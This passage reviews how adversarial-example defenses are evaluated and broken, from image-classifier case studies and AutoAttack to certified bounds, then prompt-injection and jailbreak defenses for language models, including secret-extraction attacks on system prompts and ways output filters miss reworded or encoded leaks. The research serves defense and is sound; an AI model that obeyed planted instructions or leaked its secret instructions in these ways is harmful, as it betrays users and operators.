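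Athalye and colleagues therefore require an attack designed for the new version of the defense. They compare the final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data, which engineers should not use while they are still adjusting a model. An engineer who keeps changing a model in response to its test score gradually fits the model to the test, just as a designer who keeps patching a defense until one attack fails fits the defense to that attack.

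The comparison is imperfect because an engineer who has used up a test set can collect more data from the same source, while a new adaptive attack requires someone to study the revised defense and think of a way around it. The first person to try is usually the designer, who has just spent months trying to make the defense work. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to change their mindset completely at this point and try as hard as they can to show that the defense fails.

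Other researchers can take over the testing once the designer has published a final version, but few do. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper retested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Missing code was part of the difficulty. In the ICLR retest, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating their security.

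## Why defenses tested with adaptive attacks still get broken

By 2020, designers of new defenses usually tested them with an adaptive attack of their own and reported that it had failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry examined how much such a failure proves. They broke all thirteen defenses they studied, and twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

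Three of the thirteen original papers contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, so not every case is a failed adaptive test. Because Tramèr and his co-authors chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, their success against all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They did not drop any defense after seeing the results of their attack.

The results below are for six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the ensemble trained for diversity, where it was 0.01.

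| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients and transferred examples |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defense's randomness |
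| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Loss rewarded changes that did not help |

Some of these defenses kept part of their accuracy, but the defense was not always the reason. The network used with mixup inference had 42.5% robust accuracy on its own, so mixup inference added almost nothing.

### Mistakes that recurred

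Designers often tested a defense with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers used BPDA but not EOT. Adding EOT, with 40 gradients averaged per step, lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone.

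Other tests stopped too early. The diversity ensemble's original evaluation used three closely related attacks, each run for ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three runs per image lowered it to 7%, and repeated runs of a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

Some attacks were too complicated to work. One team used a loss with four terms to fool a classifier and its detector at once. An optimizer can easily improve one term of such a loss without improving the rest. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

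The error-correcting defense kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Its designers argued that the fall in accuracy as the budget grew was evidence against gradient masking, but they missed that accuracy this high was itself a warning sign. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image entirely grey, so accuracy should not exceed about 10%. The measured accuracy was too high because a needless series of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients unstable.

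### Two of the thirteen in detail

K-Winners-Take-All deliberately destroys gradients by keeping the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Suppose $k=1$ and two units output 5.00 and 4.99. Only the first reaches the next layer, but a tiny change to the image can reverse their order so that only the second does. The loss therefore jumps between flat stretches, and the gradient describes only the stretch the image is on.

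The defense's designers also tried examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they were unlikely to disprove a claim of 50.0% accuracy. Tramèr and his co-authors instead estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

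Asymmetrical adversarial training is a harder case because its designers seemed to have done everything right, and the attackers at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The defense gives each class $i$ its own detector, with score $h_i(x)$. An ordinary classifier $f$ chooses a label, and the system rejects the image if that label's detector gives it a low score.

The designers' attack first made $f$ choose a wrong label, then maximized the score on the left below. To get past the defense, an attacker needs only the score on the right to be high:

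$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') \qquad\text{versus}\qquad h_{f(x')}(x')$$

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the attack has made $f$ label it "truck". If the ship detector has the highest score among the wrong classes, the attack keeps raising that score, even though the truck detector is the one that will reject the image. A perfect optimizer would not fix this, because the loss can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and his co-authors instead targeted one wrong class at a time, first making $f$ choose it and then raising that class's detector score. This reduced the defense's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

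### When the designer is also the attacker

A defense's designer has less reason than an outside attacker to keep looking for an attack that works, because the designer wants the attacks to fail and can publish when they do. Suppose there are ten plausible attacks on a defense and only one works. A designer who tries three at random has a 70% chance of missing it, and can then truthfully report that three adaptive attacks failed.

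The designer may also bring the same mistaken belief to both the defense and the attack used to test it. Someone who thinks adversarial examples must look unusual to a detector will probably build an attack that produces unusual examples. The asymmetrical defense suggests that a small error in a loss function can make an attack fail even when the designer has tried hard, so better incentives alone would not solve the problem.

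People who attack defenses have incentives too, since a dramatic break is easier to publish than a modest one. The bug in the first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was discovered because the defense's designer checked the attack.

### What a standard attack suite can do

One way to take the choice of attack away from the designer is to run the same attacks on every defense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

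- two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, each with a different loss
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for a small change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries

The new versions of PGD start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best image so far.

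One of the two uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the size of the logits. For the correct label $y$, its basic form is

$$-\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{\pi_1}-Z(x)_{\pi_3}}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-2/5$, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so the scaling that defeated attacks on defensive distillation has no effect on it.

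Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the best possible attack.

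Someone can always build a defense that stops a fixed suite of attacks without being robust. AutoAttack, one such suite, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses from 2020, and on two of them it succeeded only partly while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defenses that reject inputs, and it was weaker than PGD with EOT against the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

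Low accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore strong evidence against a defense, but high accuracy mostly means that the defense still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. For this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. RobustBench covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it to test a method for automatically choosing combinations of attacks.

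### Retests by outsiders and by AI agents

Independent retests avoid the designer's conflict of interest, but researchers get little credit for them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that the field does not usually count breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Researchers therefore tend to attack eight or more defenses in one paper and look for new kinds of failure, so a defense that fails in a familiar way may never get a published retest.

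Old code is another obstacle to testing defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues identified 211 diverse defense papers with public code and tried to run the code. Most of it did not work after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software, and only 46 of the papers ended up in their collection.

They used this collection to test whether language models could do the retesting. An AI agent receives the paper and code for a defense and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. The task suits automation because a program can check the answer by running the defense on the images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyze.

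| Agent | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on research code | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did better on the tidy exercises did worse on the real research code, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense did not help much, which suggests that finding the right idea was not the only difficulty.

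These results are for models available by March 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 21% may understate what they can do now. An agent could now be a useful first outside tester, but its failure to break a defense would still be little evidence that the defense is robust. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also caution that their versions of some defenses were simplified, so breaking one on the benchmark does not by itself refute the original paper.

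### Bounds that cover every attack

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label of a particular input. For example, suppose a linear classifier puts the correct class ahead by 3.0, and the absolute values of the weights that determine this lead add up to 80. With an L-infinity budget of 0.031, an attacker can reduce the lead by at most $0.031 \times 80 = 2.48$. The correct class still leads by at least 0.52, so no attack within that budget can succeed.

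One way to prove that a neural network is robust is to calculate the range of values each unit could take, using each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's. This calculation allows every unit to reach its worst value at once, even when no single image would cause that. The ranges can become so wide that the proof fails even though the network is robust.

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the layers. It adds random noise to an image many times and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top label appears with probability $p > 0.5$, no change with an L2 distance below

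$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 allows L2 distances of up to about 1.7, so this proof would not cover it. More noise can extend the radius but also makes the image harder to classify. In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

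Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defenses were not yet competitive with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbation budget was large. But a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives only an upper bound. If a proof covers 40% of test images and the best attack leaves 55% accuracy, the true robust accuracy is between the two. A better attack can lower the 55%, but not below 40% unless the proof or its implementation is faulty.

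A certificate covers only the input changes its threat model allows. That threat model is hard to define for language models, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, and a small distance limit doesn't capture which prompts the attacker may use.

### Language models and stronger attackers

Defenses for language models mostly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and prompt injections, in which someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while doing an honest user's task.

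Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers forgot the lessons of testing image-classifier defenses when they turned to jailbreaks and prompt injections. Many designers tested only against a fixed set of known attack prompts that were not written for the new defense. Others ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense.

Adapting an attack is also harder with text. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, recompute the gradient and repeat. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. The attacker has to use the gradient to choose the replacement, and its real effect can differ greatly from the effect estimated from the gradient. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string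 of 20 tokens.

Nasr and colleagues used four approaches to attack twelve published defenses: gradient-based methods, automated search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they chose the approach they thought most likely to work, and they set no tight limit on computing power.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, help a model keep to the user's task. Spotlighting marks trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, while automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks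 on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

A gradient attack did almost as well as the trained attacker against a defense that adds an optimized protective prompt, succeeding 96% of the time compared with 98%. The success rates are not comparable across the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure and those procedures differed.

#### A smaller gap in 2026

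Lipeng He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses for AI agents in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They took the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each defense, then averaged each over the seven defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

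The two averages come from different test cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which take far more computation, on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, part of the 20-point rise comes from the choice of cases, not from adaptation. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would have separated the two effects. With only 40 cases, a measured rate of 42% also has a margin of error of about 15 points, although averaging over several defenses reduces it somewhat.

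The 41.8% is much lower than most of Nasr and colleagues' rates, but that does not mean defenses had improved, because the attackers, models and computing effort differed and some of the defenses were the same.

Lipeng He and colleagues also propose a defense, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They report average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% for adaptive attacks on the two models. The result is promising, but they tested their own defense, as the designers of the thirteen defenses in 2020 originally did.

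Designers can also report their own failures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a prompt-injection detector that caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 that its designer later wrote with the detector in mind. Munirathinam also attacked another detector in the same software with 20 inputs, and the full set of detectors caught them all. But he had adapted those inputs to one detector, so they were closer to an oblivious attack on the full set.

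### Asking a model to resist, or restricting what it can do

All the language-model defenses described so far depend on a model or detector to recognize or resist an attack. Another approach is to assume that the attacker may gain control of the model, and to use ordinary program code to limit the consequences.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, learning from each round of ten attempts. All five defenses tested failed within 300 rounds. The two that lasted longest, which gave security rules priority or repeated them, failed after 247 and 277 rounds. None of the five had been fully compromised in an initial 25-round test, so a short test would have made them look much stronger.

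Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a system with an output filter. The filter runs in application code and blocks any response that contains text from the secret instructions. The paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to three runs of one configuration.

The result shows that a persuasive prompt cannot stop a string-matching program from blocking an exact copy of a secret, but it does not rule out other leaks. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching responses for the secrets and other exact text from the instructions, which is nearly the same check that the filter performs. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could pass the filter and still count as no leak.

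The filter probably weakened the attacker's search too. The search kept the attempts with the highest leak scores, but with the filter in place every score was zero, so it could not distinguish near-successes from hopeless attempts. PGD has the same problem on a flat loss surface, which gives it no direction. A stronger test would use an attacker who knows how the filter works and would measure separately whether the secret can be recovered. The study also did not test multi-message conversations, and some of its researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

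Application code alone was not enough. One failed defense screened incoming messages with both fixed rules and a model, and it was the first to fail, after 39 rounds. An attacker can phrase a request for a secret in endless ways, while the filter on outgoing text had only a short list of strings to look for.

Defenses that relied on the model also gave some protection. When Deep and colleagues combined all of them without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30, so only less important text had leaked.

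Restrictions on an agent can apply to its actions as well as its text. Suppose an agent reads a customer's email and has access to a payment system. A designer could train it to ignore instructions in emails, but an attacker who found wording that worked could still take the customer's money. The designer could instead have the software around the model disable payments whenever the task is to summarize email, so that even an attacker with complete control of the model could not make a payment.

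This resembles a certified bound, because the argument covers every possible prompt, not only those someone has tried. The argument holds only if the program enforces the rule correctly, and it covers only the actions the rule forbids. The attacker in this example could still make the agent write a false summary.

An agent's actions are harder to restrict when its task requires acting on outside text, such as paying whichever invoices arrive by email. Some systems, including CaMeL and IPIGuard, plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted data, so the data cannot change the plan. Lipeng He and colleagues left these systems out of their comparison because a fair test would need tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on what the agent reads.
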